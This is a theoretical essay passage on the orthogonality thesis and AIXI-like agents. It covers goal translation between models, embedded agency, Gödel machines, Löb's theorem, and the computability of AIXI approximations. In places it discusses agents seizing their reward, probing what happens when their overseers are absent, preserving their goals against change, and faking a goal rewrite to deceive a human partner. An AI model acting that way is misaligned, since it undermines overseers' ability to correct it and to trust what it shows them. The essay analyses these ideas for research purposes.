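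Matching how two models behave doesn't always determine how to translate a goal from one to the other. Suppose the old model contains a coin that shows heads or tails, and the only action is to turn it over. The new model has states X and Y, and the same action switches between them. Heads matches X as well as it matches Y, but one choice preserves the goal of having heads up and the other reverses it. The agent could choose between them by checking which state produces the image of a head, but this relies on the image being genuine. When no mapping between the models fits well, as when the old goal refers to something that doesn't exist, the closest match may have little to do with what the designer wanted.

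In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell studied when a translation is certain to exist between two agents whose models make the same predictions but use different hidden variables. One of their central ideas has a short proof. Suppose that weighing a stone and shining light through it would each reveal whether it is a diamond, so the two tests always agree. Suppose also that another model has a variable M, and that the tests are independent once M is known. They can then always agree only if M fixes both results. M must therefore determine whether the stone is a diamond, however different the two models look inside.

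This is progress on the diamond problem because it identifies concepts that an agent can carry from one model to another. It does not cover goals whose objects leave no such repeated traces. It also does not solve the problem of false percepts, because if somebody can fake both tests at once, the tests share the appearance of a diamond, not an actual diamond. Wyeth and Hutter's utility-based AIXI, from the same year, still relies on the designer to identify the diamonds.

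### Starting with the right model

These difficulties don't arise if the designer knows the model and understands what it describes. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell of a grid is alive or dead and changes by a fixed rule. The designer can define a "block" as a square of four live cells surrounded by dead cells, and define utility as the number of blocks on the grid after 1,000 steps. For an agent that controls a few cells and sees only part of the grid, u(h) is the expected number of blocks at that step given its history h, and exhaustive search finds the best policy. If the agent's controls include a delusion box, the model describes the box too, so blocks that appear only in the agent's observations don't count toward u(h).

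Unlike AIXI, exhaustive search therefore provides an agent that plans perfectly for a goal about the external world. This refutes the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent will eventually seize its own reward, at least for agents outside the world they model. It also supports premise 3 for any goal definable in the vocabulary of a correct model. Armstrong's calculator relies on the same assumption.

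The drawback is that the agent no longer discovers how its world works. A designer can restore part of this ability by specifying what the world is made of but not the laws it follows. Suppose the agent knows that its world is a grid of two-state cells, and that each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its eight neighbours. Nine cells have 2⁹ = 512 possible arrangements, and a rule has to give a result for each, so there are 2⁵¹² possible rules. The agent can start with equal weights on all of them and update by Bayes' rule. Every hypothesis describes the same kind of cells, so the number of blocks is well defined in all of them, and the agent can pursue a goal about its world while learning which rule governs it.

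This agent can't learn that its world isn't a grid of cells. On Legg and Hutter's measure, which averages over all computable environments, that is a serious weakness. A critic can therefore reject premise 2 for this agent by arguing that high intelligence includes the ability to replace one's basic concepts. A defender can reply that an agent built with the right concepts never needs to replace them, and that the thesis requires only one capable agent for each goal.

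Human experience suggests that an agent can replace its concepts and still keep a goal about the world. People wanted diamonds long before anyone knew about atoms, and when chemists discovered in the eighteenth century that diamond is a form of carbon, jewellers didn't have to decide again what they were looking for. This example doesn't show that an AIXI-like agent could do the same for any goal, because humans are not optimal agents and wanting diamonds is only one goal. But it makes it hard to argue that learning what the world is made of must destroy a goal based on older concepts.

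## Agents that are part of their world and can change themselves

Exhaustive search and AIXI both act on their worlds from outside. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to a person playing a video game, who sends in button presses and gets back pixels. The player can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and nothing in the game can change how he thinks. A robot in a workshop, by contrast, is made of the same kind of matter as the machines around it. It is much smaller than the world it has to predict, and a falling object can change how it thinks. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents *embedded*.

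AIXI's formula separates it from its world. The environment programs read actions and print percepts, but they can't change the rule that chooses the actions. AIXI is also larger than its world, in the sense that every program in its mixture is computable and AIXI is not. An agent that searches exhaustively is literally larger, because it writes out a tree of everything that could happen. An agent inside the world can't do that, because its tree would have to describe the memory that holds the tree.

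### The anvil

Suppose AIXI controls a robot and considers dropping an anvil on the computer that calculates its choices. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, AIXI could predict what a camera pointed at the computer would show, but it has no hypothesis in which the damage changes how it chooses. It always expects to choose its future actions by the same reasoning, with its memories intact.

A milder accident shows where the formula goes wrong. Suppose that pressing a button yields 3 clips but scrambles the agent's processor. Ten steps remain, and at each one the agent can take an action that makes a clip or one that makes nothing. A scrambled agent picks between them at random, so pressing the button yields 3 + 5 = 8 clips on average, while leaving it alone yields 10. But the formula takes a maximum at every later step, as if the agent would still pick the best action. It therefore gives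 pressing the button a value of 3 + 10 = 13, so the agent presses it.

The essay presents the debate as a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI. The defender first suggests that programmers punish the agent for approaching anything dangerous. The reply is that the agent would learn what its programmers notice, which may differ from what would destroy it. The agent would also see that punishment comes when the programmers' hands approach a certain button, and it might test what happens without the hands.

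The defender then suggests that AIXI could learn about its hardware by experience. Its programmers could put a magnet next to one fuse, let the agent notice an arm slowing down, and then make many other harmless changes. This seems right but incomplete. AIXI's mixture includes programs in which the agent's actions have random effects once the button has gone down, and in those programs the button has its correct value of 8. But an agent can't experience fatal damage and then learn from it.

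Another proposal is to add hypotheses in which percepts end. AIXI's mixture already contains programs that stop printing, so the dispute is about how much weight they get. A program that prints the agent's history and then stops when the anvil falls is longer than at least one program that prints the same history and carries on. If the stopping rule takes 20 extra bits, the program that stops gets about a millionth of the other's weight. The defender points out that some sequences do suggest an ending, as 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 suggests a 2 and then zeros. The essay's reply is that this is true, but a robot's long and varied history probably wouldn't look like a countdown just before a fatal fall.

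Finally, the defender argues that AIXI will come to rely on a theory that treats its computer as one more physical object if that theory predicts better than its rivals. The essay replies that simpler programs will match the theory's predictions about everything observed so far and differ only about accidents that have never happened. This reply is not conclusive. A program that simulates the physics of the workshop and reads the percepts off the robot's camera cable needs no special rule for the anvil, because the simulated cable breaks along with everything else.

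Whoever is right, the dispute is about how well AIXI predicts, so it affects premise 2, that the constructed agent is highly intelligent. It doesn't favour any particular goal, because an AIXI that wanted human welfare would misjudge damage to its processor in the same way.

### Universal agents that predict themselves

The most direct way to make AIXI part of its world is to have it predict its own actions as well as its percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* studies a version called joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's weights to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. This change can damage learning even in a very simple environment. If each percept copies the action before it, there is an infinite sequence of actions along which joint AIXI's predictions never become reliable. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 fixes this problem for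 every deterministic environment. The problematic sequence is one an adversary would pick, and it is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever produce it.

The problem arises because AIXI's own behaviour need not follow any program in its mixture. A more developed repair uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves use it. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. An agent that uses it can have hypotheses about worlds that contain agents like itself.

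*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work. Its agents assign probabilities to whole universes, each of which produces the agent's actions as well as its percepts. An agent evaluates an action by predicting what would happen if it learned that it had taken that action. It therefore treats its choice as evidence about the rest of the universe, including other agents.

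Suppose two copies of a program each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If an agent believes its twin will match its choice with probability q, its expected score is 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) for defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7. Classical game theory treats the twin's move as independent of the agent's, so the agent should defect, because defecting scores more whatever the twin does.

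Like AIXI, these agents aim to maximize a discounted sum of rewards that arrive with their percepts. The rewards could stand for paperclips or anything else, and the guarantee that the agents' predictions converge when the true universe is among their hypotheses doesn't depend on rewards. One could probably replace the rewards with a utility function over histories, as in utility-based AIXI, but Meulemans and colleagues prove their results for rewards.

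However, beliefs are less separate from goals here than in AIXI. AIXI's actions do not by themselves change the probability it assigns to any environment, but an agent that treats its actions as evidence can update on them. Two such agents with different goals may therefore hold different beliefs as soon as they choose different actions, before either sees a result. An agent of this kind can even get stuck in its usual policy because it believes that departing from it would be a sign of living in a universe with little reward. The rule for forming beliefs is still the same whatever the goal.

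Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that can predict themselves, but they set aside the possibility that an agent or its environment might modify the agent's policy. They also leave open how an agent could safely change its own goals.

### A goal within the agent's reach

A critic can therefore object that AIXI keeps its goal only because its designer put the utility function where the agent can't change it. In a physical machine, the function is stored in memory, and a clever enough machine could read and overwrite it. Perhaps every mind with that power would end up with one of a few goals, either because it came to find the others pointless or because the others don't survive repeated rewriting. AIXI doesn't rule this out, because its formula has no step for rewriting the utility function.

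The usual answer, which Häggström gave to Müller and Cannon, is that the agent judges any change to its goal by the goal it has at the time. An agent is more likely to achieve what it now wants if it goes on wanting it, so it tends to preserve its goal. Bostrom calls this tendency *goal-content integrity*.

In the workshop, suppose the clip maximizer could turn itself into a staple maximizer before it starts. If it keeps its goal, it will choose machine A and make 2.5 clips on average. If it changes, it will choose machine B and make 3 staples and no clips. It keeps its goal because it prefers 2.5 clips to none. The staple maximizer, offered the opposite change, also keeps its goal because it prefers 3 staples to none.

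For agents that plan perfectly, this generalizes. Let π* be the best policy for the utility function u. An agent that replaced u with some other function would follow some policy π, and

EU(π) ≤ EU(π*)

where u measures expected utility on both sides. So no change of goal can improve the agent's prospects by its present standard. The proof works for every utility function that has an optimal policy. It permits harmless changes, since a new goal that led to the same actions would score equally well. It also assumes that a goal affects the world only through the actions it leads to.

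Bostrom's argument covers only final goals, since an agent should revise its instrumental goals whenever it learns something relevant. He adds that software can copy itself and switch bodies, so an artificial agent may have more reason to preserve its goal than to preserve any particular machine.

### The Gödel machine

An agent that already plans perfectly has little to gain from rewriting itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that starts with a mediocre program and can rewrite any part of it. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a formal system can make statements about itself.

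1. Its initial software contains an ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, what the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function, which takes the cost of computing into account.
2. While the problem solver acts, the searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now would lead to higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is.
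3. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace even the searcher.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 for each task, which takes it 10 steps. A proposed rewrite takes 50 steps to install, cuts each task to 5 steps, and deletes the proof searcher. Installing it would earn 950/5 = 190, whereas the original problem solver would earn only 100. But if the machine keeps its current software, it also keeps the searcher. Suppose the searcher would find, after 100 steps, a rewrite that takes 50 steps to install and cuts each task to 2 steps. Waiting would then earn 10 during the first 100 steps and 850/2 = 425 after the installation, or 435 in total. The first rewrite is worse than waiting, so a machine with true axioms can't prove that it is better. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative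 to its resources and its original method of searching for proofs.

The designer chooses the utility function. Schmidhuber's standard example is expected future reward, but a later survey, *2006* (2007), describes the goal as an "arbitrary user-defined utility function". The function can depend on the state of the environment as well as the machine's own state, so it can refer to paperclips directly if the axioms describe them. A Gödel machine with true axioms and a utility function for paperclips would give up that function only if doing so led to more paperclips. The design therefore meets the critic's objection, because the machine can rewrite itself and the designer still chooses its goal.

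The proof requirement limits how intelligent the machine can become, because it has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. Schmidhuber grants that for some environments and utility functions, the machine would never prove any rewrite useful. In those cases it would never become more intelligent than its first program. He calls such examples pathological, so they are probably among the exceptions that Bostrom's "more or less" allows.

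### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Proving that a rewrite is useful becomes harder if the new program will also act on proofs. Suppose an agent wants to activate a successor that will do only what the successor can prove to be safe. The agent first has to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. If both use the same axioms, the agent has to prove that its own system of proof is reliable.

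A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this impossible. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. A system that could prove this conditional for every statement could therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1. So a consistent system can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. The agent could trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could trust only an even weaker one, and later successors would gradually lose the ability to prove anything useful. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure of trust the *Löbian obstacle*.

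Löb's theorem can even mislead an agent about its own choices. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take either $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". If the program proves P, it takes the $5. P is then true, because the program doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. The program can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P, so it takes the $5.

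Researchers studying these problems ask which properties of an agent *tile*. *Seeking Collaborators* defines a set of properties as tiling if no self-modification will change them when both an agent and its successor have them. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves in this way, and proposes two that avoid the problem.

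An agent can also rely on probabilities instead of proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong gave no positive result, but they sketch some basic ones for agents that maximize expected utility. Their agents use versions of updateless decision theory, in which, roughly, an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations.

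This work is unfinished, but the obstacle comes from the logic of proof and does not depend on the agent's goals. If it stops a paperclip maximizer from approving a successor, it also stops an agent that cares about people. Löb's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect loyal successors to be harder to design for some goals than for others.

### When changing a goal serves it

The argument that an agent will keep its goal assumes that the goal matters only through the agent's actions. Bostrom lists four situations in which this fails and an agent may have reason to change its final goal:

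- *Social signalling*: other agents can see its goals and decide on that basis whether to deal with it.
- *Social preferences*: other agents care what its goals are, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- *Preferences about its own goals*: it wants, for example, to become the kind of agent that compassion moves.
- *Storage costs*: part of its utility function takes up more resources than it is worth, because it covers situations that will hardly ever arise.

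Miller and colleagues illustrate signalling with a game between a clip-maximizing AI and a woman called Alice. Alice can help the AI make 10 clips, and it promises her a reward that would leave it with one clip fewer. Once she has helped, giving her the reward would only reduce its clip total, so it would break its promise. Alice foresees this and doesn't help. If the AI visibly rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is worth −100, Alice helps, and the AI ends up with 9 clips instead of none. It would do better still by faking the change, so Alice should insist on evidence that is hard to fake.

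A series of such bargains can lead to an outcome the agent would have rejected at the start. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance by each giving the two goals equal weight. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens them with war unless they adopt its goal. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now wants there to be no paperclips. It could have protected itself by agreeing to the first change only on the condition that any later changes also serve its original goal, but its allies might then have trusted it less.

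Miller and colleagues argue that fierce competition could make AIs' goals converge. They imagine many AIs that have the same technology, compete for scarce resources without coordinating, and die if they fall slightly behind. If an AI gets more resources by giving more weight to goals that influence others in its favour, the survivors will be those that give such goals nearly all the weight, and they may end up with almost the same utility function. Miller and colleagues also describe why goals might not fully converge. The AIs might agree to limit the competition. Aggressive agents might do well among passive ones but badly among each other, so that both kinds survive. An AI that started as a paperclip maximizer would also probably keep some small weight on paperclips.

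None of these cases shows that a highly intelligent agent can't have a given goal. In each of Miller and colleagues' examples, a capable agent already has the goal and changes it either because doing so serves the original goal or because the agent couldn't otherwise survive the competition. A clip maximizer that refused every bargain would still be a highly intelligent clip maximizer, though it might not survive long among fierce competitors. The cases do refute the claim that an intelligent agent will keep the same final goal in every environment, but the orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom and Armstrong defend it, doesn't include that claim.

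## Uncomputability and the computable versions of AIXI

AIXI also differs from any agent inside the world in that no program can calculate its actions. The reason is the *halting problem*. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, making the prediction wrong.

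AIXI's formula has this problem because it adds up the weights of all programs that print a given percept, and a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print that percept later.

### An environment that AIXI can't survive computing

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) proves that AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal machine defines its prior. The proof also uses diagonalization. It scales total reward so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a total of 1.

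1. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's action after every history.
2. A programmer could then use it to write a hostile environment, which pays 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 forever once the agent does anything else.
3. This environment is computable, so AIXI's mixture gives it some positive weight w.
4. In this environment, AIXI receives 0 at every step. Since AIXI learns to predict its own rewards, the total it expects falls towards 0 and eventually below w.
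5. The hostile environment fits everything AIXI has seen, so its weight is still at least w. Doing something else therefore has an expected value of at least w.
6. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected value, so it can't expect less than w. This contradicts step 4.

A version that maximizes paperclips is also uncomputable, because a hostile environment could withhold paperclips. But the proof works only for goals that an environment can prevent the agent from achieving. For example, if an agent's only goal is to pull the left lever on its first step, a one-line program can follow the optimal policy.

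*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* argues that our universe is probably computable, because current physical theories are computable and a finite region with finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information and change state only finitely often per second. If the universe is computable, no machine in it could act as AIXI would in every situation, and AIXI itself shows only that its combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible.

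### Guesses that settle without notice

A program can still approximate some things that it can't compute. For example, it can guess whether another program halts by running that program, printing "no" at first, and switching to "yes" if the program halts. The guess changes at most once and ends up correct, but a reader can't tell from a "no" whether it is final. Logicians call a quantity *limit computable* if some program's guesses converge to it.

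Suppose program A from the two-lever example takes a million steps to print its first reward, and program B takes ten. A calculation that stops after a thousand steps finds only B, so it recommends the right lever. One that runs for a million steps also finds A, which has more weight, so it recommends the left lever. Another program that is still running at that point could change the recommendation again.

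Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approximate it and it would be useless in practice. They place agents on a scale called the arithmetical hierarchy. The relevant levels, Δ⁰₁ to Δ⁰₄, are as follows.

- *Level 1*: a program prints the answer and stops.
- *Level 2*: a program prints guesses that settle on the answer, with no signal that they have settled.
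- *Level 3*: the program at level 2 may also consult an imaginary device that answers every halting question about ordinary programs.
- *Level 4*: the device can also answer halting questions about programs that use the level 3 device.

The table gives the lowest level that Leike and Hutter prove sufficient for each agent. A policy is "within ε" if its value is never more than a chosen small amount ε below the best possible.

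| Agent | Best policy | Policy within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer that knows its computable environment | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| AIXI, counting every reward it receives | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| AIXI, with Hutter's original infinite-horizon value | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| Knowledge-seeking agents, finite horizon | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| Knowledge-seeking agents, infinite horizon | Level 4 | Level 3 |

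Near-optimal policies are easier to approximate than optimal ones because of ties. If two levers are both worth exactly 0.5, the recommendation might keep switching between them as the estimates change. An agent that can accept a loss of 0.01 avoids this by keeping its current choice unless the other lever looks better by more than 0.005. The accepted loss can also shrink towards zero as the agent gets older.

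Hutter's original value counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the interaction ends, while another gives 0.01 and the interaction continues forever with no further reward. The original formula favours the second action. Counting every reward fixes this and also lowers the level of uncomputability, because if rewards are never negative, the estimated total never falls as the calculation extends further ahead.

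Leike and Hutter state without qualification in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but they prove this only for the original formula with a specially built universal machine. For the corrected formula, they prove that AIXI is uncomputable and that level 3 is enough, but the bounds they list don't exclude level 2.

Even a near-optimal version of AIXI can be uncomputable. For another specially built universal machine, one environment may show the agent a code for a program and then make it choose between two actions. One action gives a reward of ½ forever, and the other gives a reward of 1 forever if the program halts but otherwise leads to the end of the interaction. The prior gives this environment so much weight that any policy within 1/9 of the best value must choose correctly for every program, and so would solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter leave open whether every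 universal machine has this effect.

The first row of the table shows that the difficulty comes mainly from learning. An agent that knows its environment and discounts reward by a factor of 0.99 per step can ignore everything after 459 steps and lose at most 1% of the possible value. Exhaustive search can cover those steps, so a near-optimal policy is computable. The search is intractable, however, because with two actions and two percepts there are about 10²⁷⁶ histories of that length.

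### Which utility functions keep AIXI approximable

The rows for knowledge-seeking agents show that changing an agent's goal can raise the level that Leike and Hutter's method guarantees. Over an infinite horizon, the estimated value of knowledge can fall as well as rise, so the argument they use for reward does not work here.

For general utility functions, Wyeth and Hutter prove a result about values that can be approximated *from below*, meaning that some program prints rising numbers that approach the value. The value of the best policy has this property if three conditions hold:

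- The utility function is never negative.
- A program can approximate the utility function from below.
- A history that ends early gets the value of its worst possible continuation, as under their pessimistic rule.

A discounted count of clips seen meets the first two conditions, because the count so far is always a lower bound on the total. The theorem concerns the value of the best policy, not the policy itself. An agent has to compare values to choose an action, and lower bounds on two values aren't enough to tell which is larger. Leike and Hutter's method for deriving near-optimal policies from values would probably work here too, which would put near-optimal agents with such goals at level 2.

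The result can fail if some rewards are negative and a history that ends early keeps the total reward it had reached. For example, if rewards that were zero or positive change sign, a program can approximate the value from above but typically not from below. This value is still limit computable, so the change of sign alone doesn't make the agent impossible to approximate.

A harder case is an uncomputable goal, such as correctly answering whether a program named in the agent's first percept halts. Utility is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Utility-based AIXI can be given this goal because the utility depends only on the agent's first few steps, which makes the utility function continuous. But no program can approximate this function from below, because a rising value for a correct "no" would show that the named program never halts. The ideal agent can therefore have a wider range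 of goals than Wyeth and Hutter's theorem covers.

### A table for each lifetime

For an agent with a fixed lifetime, there is a computable version of AIXI for every goal. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, point out that only finitely many policies differ within a given number of steps. Some program therefore contains AIXI's best policy for a lifetime of 100 steps as a finite table. But no single program can produce the right table for every lifetime.

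For any lifetime and any utility function over histories of that length, there is a program, in the form of a lookup table, that acts exactly as AIXI with that utility function would. An existence proof doesn't require anyone to find the table. Even the goal of answering halting questions has such a table, because only finitely many questions fit into a percept. The tables support part of premise 5, the step from unlimited agents to limited ones, because they replace uncomputable agents with computable ones without excluding any goals.

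Lookup tables don't make the agents tractable. Even with only two possible percepts, a table for 100 steps needs about 10³⁰ entries. Like Ned Block's lookup machine, agents that use such tables also count as intelligent only if intelligence doesn't require efficiency.

### AIXItl

Hutter introduced a computable agent in the same paper as AIXI. He first considered limiting the environments in the mixture to programs of a certain length and running time. That makes the mixture computable, but the agent still has to evaluate it for every possible sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon. With two actions and two percepts, looking 20 steps ahead takes about 10¹² evaluations.

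Hutter's second design, AIXItl, searches through programs that choose actions. Each program reads the history and prints an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. He calls the method a "best vote".

1. The designer chooses a maximum length l for programs, a maximum running time t for each step of the agent's life, and a maximum length for proofs.
2. Before acting, AIXItl goes through every possible proof up to the maximum length. It keeps each program of at most l bits for which it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its expected reward under AIXI's mixture.
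3. At each step of its life, it runs all these programs on the history. A program that doesn't finish within time t gets an estimate of 0.
4. It takes the action printed by the program with the highest estimate.

Without the proofs, a useless program that always printed the highest possible estimate would win every vote.

Hutter's guarantee covers every program that is at most l bits long, takes at most time t per step, and has a proof of the required kind within the length limit. After every history, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as any such program's. Hutter ranks agents by these estimates, so in his terms AIXItl is at least as intelligent as each of these programs.

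The guarantee compares estimates, not results. Suppose three programs are short and fast enough:

| Program | Expected reward | Its own estimate | Proof found? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | Yes |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | Yes |
| C | 0.2 | 1.0 | No |

AIXItl discards C and follows A, although B would earn more. The guarantee doesn't cover an excellent program if every proof that it never overestimates its own expected reward is too long.

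Each step takes time of order t · 2^l. A program of 1,000 bits takes up about as much space as one sentence of text, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰¹. The search for proofs happens only once, but takes time of order n² · 2ⁿ for proofs of up to n bits. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter says that the ideal agent would need only time t and be at least as intelligent as every other program that fast, but that such an agent may not exist. He settles for time c · t, where the constant c is 2^l, so allowing programs to be ten bits longer makes each step about a thousand times slower. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the similar point that brute-force approximations in general need very rapidly growing computing power for linear gains in intelligence.

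Hutter designed AIXItl to seek reward, but a designer could substitute another utility function by requiring proofs that each program's estimate doesn't exceed its expected utility. The function would have to be defined in the language of the proofs and have a known minimum, which would replace 0 as the estimate for programs that run out of time. It wouldn't have to be computable, because AIXItl only checks proofs about it. For example, if the goal were to correctly answer whether given programs halt, a program that ran the given program for a while before answering might have a provable estimate above 0.

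This flexibility doesn't ensure good performance. If the capable programs for some goal have no short proofs, AIXItl may follow a program with a very low estimate. Nobody can test how much this varies between goals, because AIXItl is far too slow to run with useful limits.

### Monte Carlo AIXI

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), by Joel Veness and colleagues, describes MC-AIXI-CTW, a version of AIXI they built that runs on an ordinary computer. "CTW" stands for *context tree weighting*, the method that replaces Solomonoff's mixture of all programs. It predicts each bit of the next percept from at most the last D bits of the history. Its hypotheses are trees that specify which of those bits matter.

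As *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) explains, the agent can average over all these trees without listing them. Let n be a context, meaning a string of recent bits, and let C(n) be the probability that a simple counting rule gives to the bits that have followed n. The averaged probability is

P(n) = ½ C(n) + ½ P(n0) · P(n1)

where n0 and n1 are the contexts that look one bit further back. At depth D, where the agent can't look back any further, P(n) is just C(n). Half the weight goes to the hypothesis that earlier bits don't matter, and half to hypotheses that split the context again. Larger trees therefore get less weight, as longer programs do in AIXI.

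Under the counting rule, the probability that the next bit is a 1 after *a* zeros and *b* ones is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1). Suppose D is 1 and the agent sees a 0 followed by 101010. If the previous bit doesn't matter, the rule gives these six bits a probability of 5/1024. If it does matter, the agent keeps separate counts for the bits that follow a 0 and those that follow a 1. Each group of three identical bits then has a probability of 5/16, so the six bits together have a probability of 25/256. This is 20 times as high, so the agent is already about 95% confident that the previous bit matters.

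MC-AIXI-CTW also approximates planning. Expectimax examines every possible future, whereas MC-AIXI-CTW uses its model to simulate a sample of them and tries promising actions more often. Sampling works well because the error depends on the number of samples, not the number of possible futures. If rewards total between 0 and 1, the average of 1,000 simulations of a fixed policy is typically within 0.02 of the true value.

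Veness and colleagues tested the agent on small mazes, noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man that showed it only part of the board. It started without knowing the rules and came close to optimal play in several of the smaller games. Leike and Hutter count this work among the "impressive applications" that AIXI inspired. But unlike AIXI, the agent can't learn every computable environment, because it can't learn a pattern that depends on information more than D bits in the past unless later percepts also reveal that information.

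The tests covered several tasks but only one final goal, because the agent always maximized reward. Replacing reward with a utility function over the simulated histories would be easy. The function would have to be computable and fast to evaluate, since the planner might score thousands of futures before each action.

AIXIjs, the software demonstration with the reward-tampering tile, runs reward maximizers and different types of knowledge-seeking agents in small grid worlds, using the same kind of sampled planning. The type of knowledge seeker matters because, as Leike and Hutter explain, an agent that seeks unpredictable percepts gets distracted by noise, while one that seeks information about which hypothesis is true does not. These experiments show that a designer can replace the goal in a working program, but only for a few goals that are easy to calculate.

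### Self-AIXI and later versions

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead of searching through them. It keeps one mixture of hypotheses about the environment and another about its own behaviour. For each possible action, it estimates the reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as it expects itself to. It takes the action with the highest estimate and updates its expectations about itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that people plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will follow.

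*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) compares the method to temporal-difference learning, a standard technique in which an agent gradually corrects its estimates of future reward. Self-AIXI is still uncomputable because it learns with universal mixtures.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's, but later work casts doubt on this. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.5 or press a button. If it presses the button, it can then press a second one for a total reward of 1, while any other action leaves it with 0. AIXI assumes it will choose well later, so it values pressing the first button at 1 and presses it. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 30% chance of pressing the second button, it values pressing the first at 0.3 and takes the 0.5. It then never reaches the second button or learns that it would have pressed it.

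Meulemans and colleagues give a counterexample to convergence that also applies to agents planning any fixed number of steps ahead. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) objects that the original proof relied on unjustified assumptions, and proposes that the agent occasionally act at random. In the example, randomly pressing the first button would lead the agent to the second and correct its view of itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* instead proves theorems about Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that lets agents reason about programs like themselves.

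All these results concern reward. A designer could make Self-AIXI estimate expected utility instead, but what it had learned about its own behaviour under the old goal would then be out of date. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* also studies a version of Self-AIXI whose objective has an extra term with an adjustable weight λ. The paper relates this term to empowerment, which is roughly an agent's influence over its own future. If λ is above 0, the agent pursues something besides the goal its designer supplied, but the term is optional, since setting λ to 0 gives back the original Self-AIXI.

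*A Model-Free Universal AI* goes further by introducing an agent, AIQI, that has no model of the environment. AIQI learns to predict the total reward over the next H steps directly from its history and the action it is considering. It rounds these totals down to one of M levels to make them easier to predict. The rounding error is always less than 1/M. With M = 10, a total of 0.37 becomes 0.3.

AIQI could learn to predict clips instead of reward, as long as it could calculate from its percepts how many clips the last H steps had produced. But once trained, it couldn't change goals as easily as AIXI. An AIXI that had learned how a workshop runs could use that knowledge to make staples, whereas an AIQI trained on clips would have learned only how many clips to expect and would have to learn about staples separately. This difficulty doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis.

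## Whether every goal survives limits on computation

Lookup tables and AIXItl are computable, but no physical machine could store a table that covers a usefully long lifetime, or run AIXItl with limits high enough to be useful. So premise 5 of the constructive argument, that what holds for unlimited agents also holds for limited ones, needs its own support.

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions and ten possible percepts. Each step multiplies the number of possible histories by 100, so after fifty steps there are 100⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ of them. A computer that had scored a billion billion histories every second since the universe began, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, would have covered fewer than one in 10⁶⁴. No physical agent can plan by scoring every history, whatever its goal.

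### How hard planning is

An agent can sometimes avoid listing every possible history. Suppose it sees the complete state of its world, which has 1,000 possible states, and its utility is a sum of rewards that depend only on the current state and action. With 10 actions and 50 time steps, it has to evaluate only 1,000 × 10 × 50 = 500,000 combinations of state, action and time. If it wants an even number of paperclips, it must also remember whether the count so far is odd or even, which doubles the number of combinations to a million. If its goal depends on every detail of the past, it needs a separate state for each history and must search exhaustively. Limits on computation can therefore affect some goals much more than others, even in the same world.

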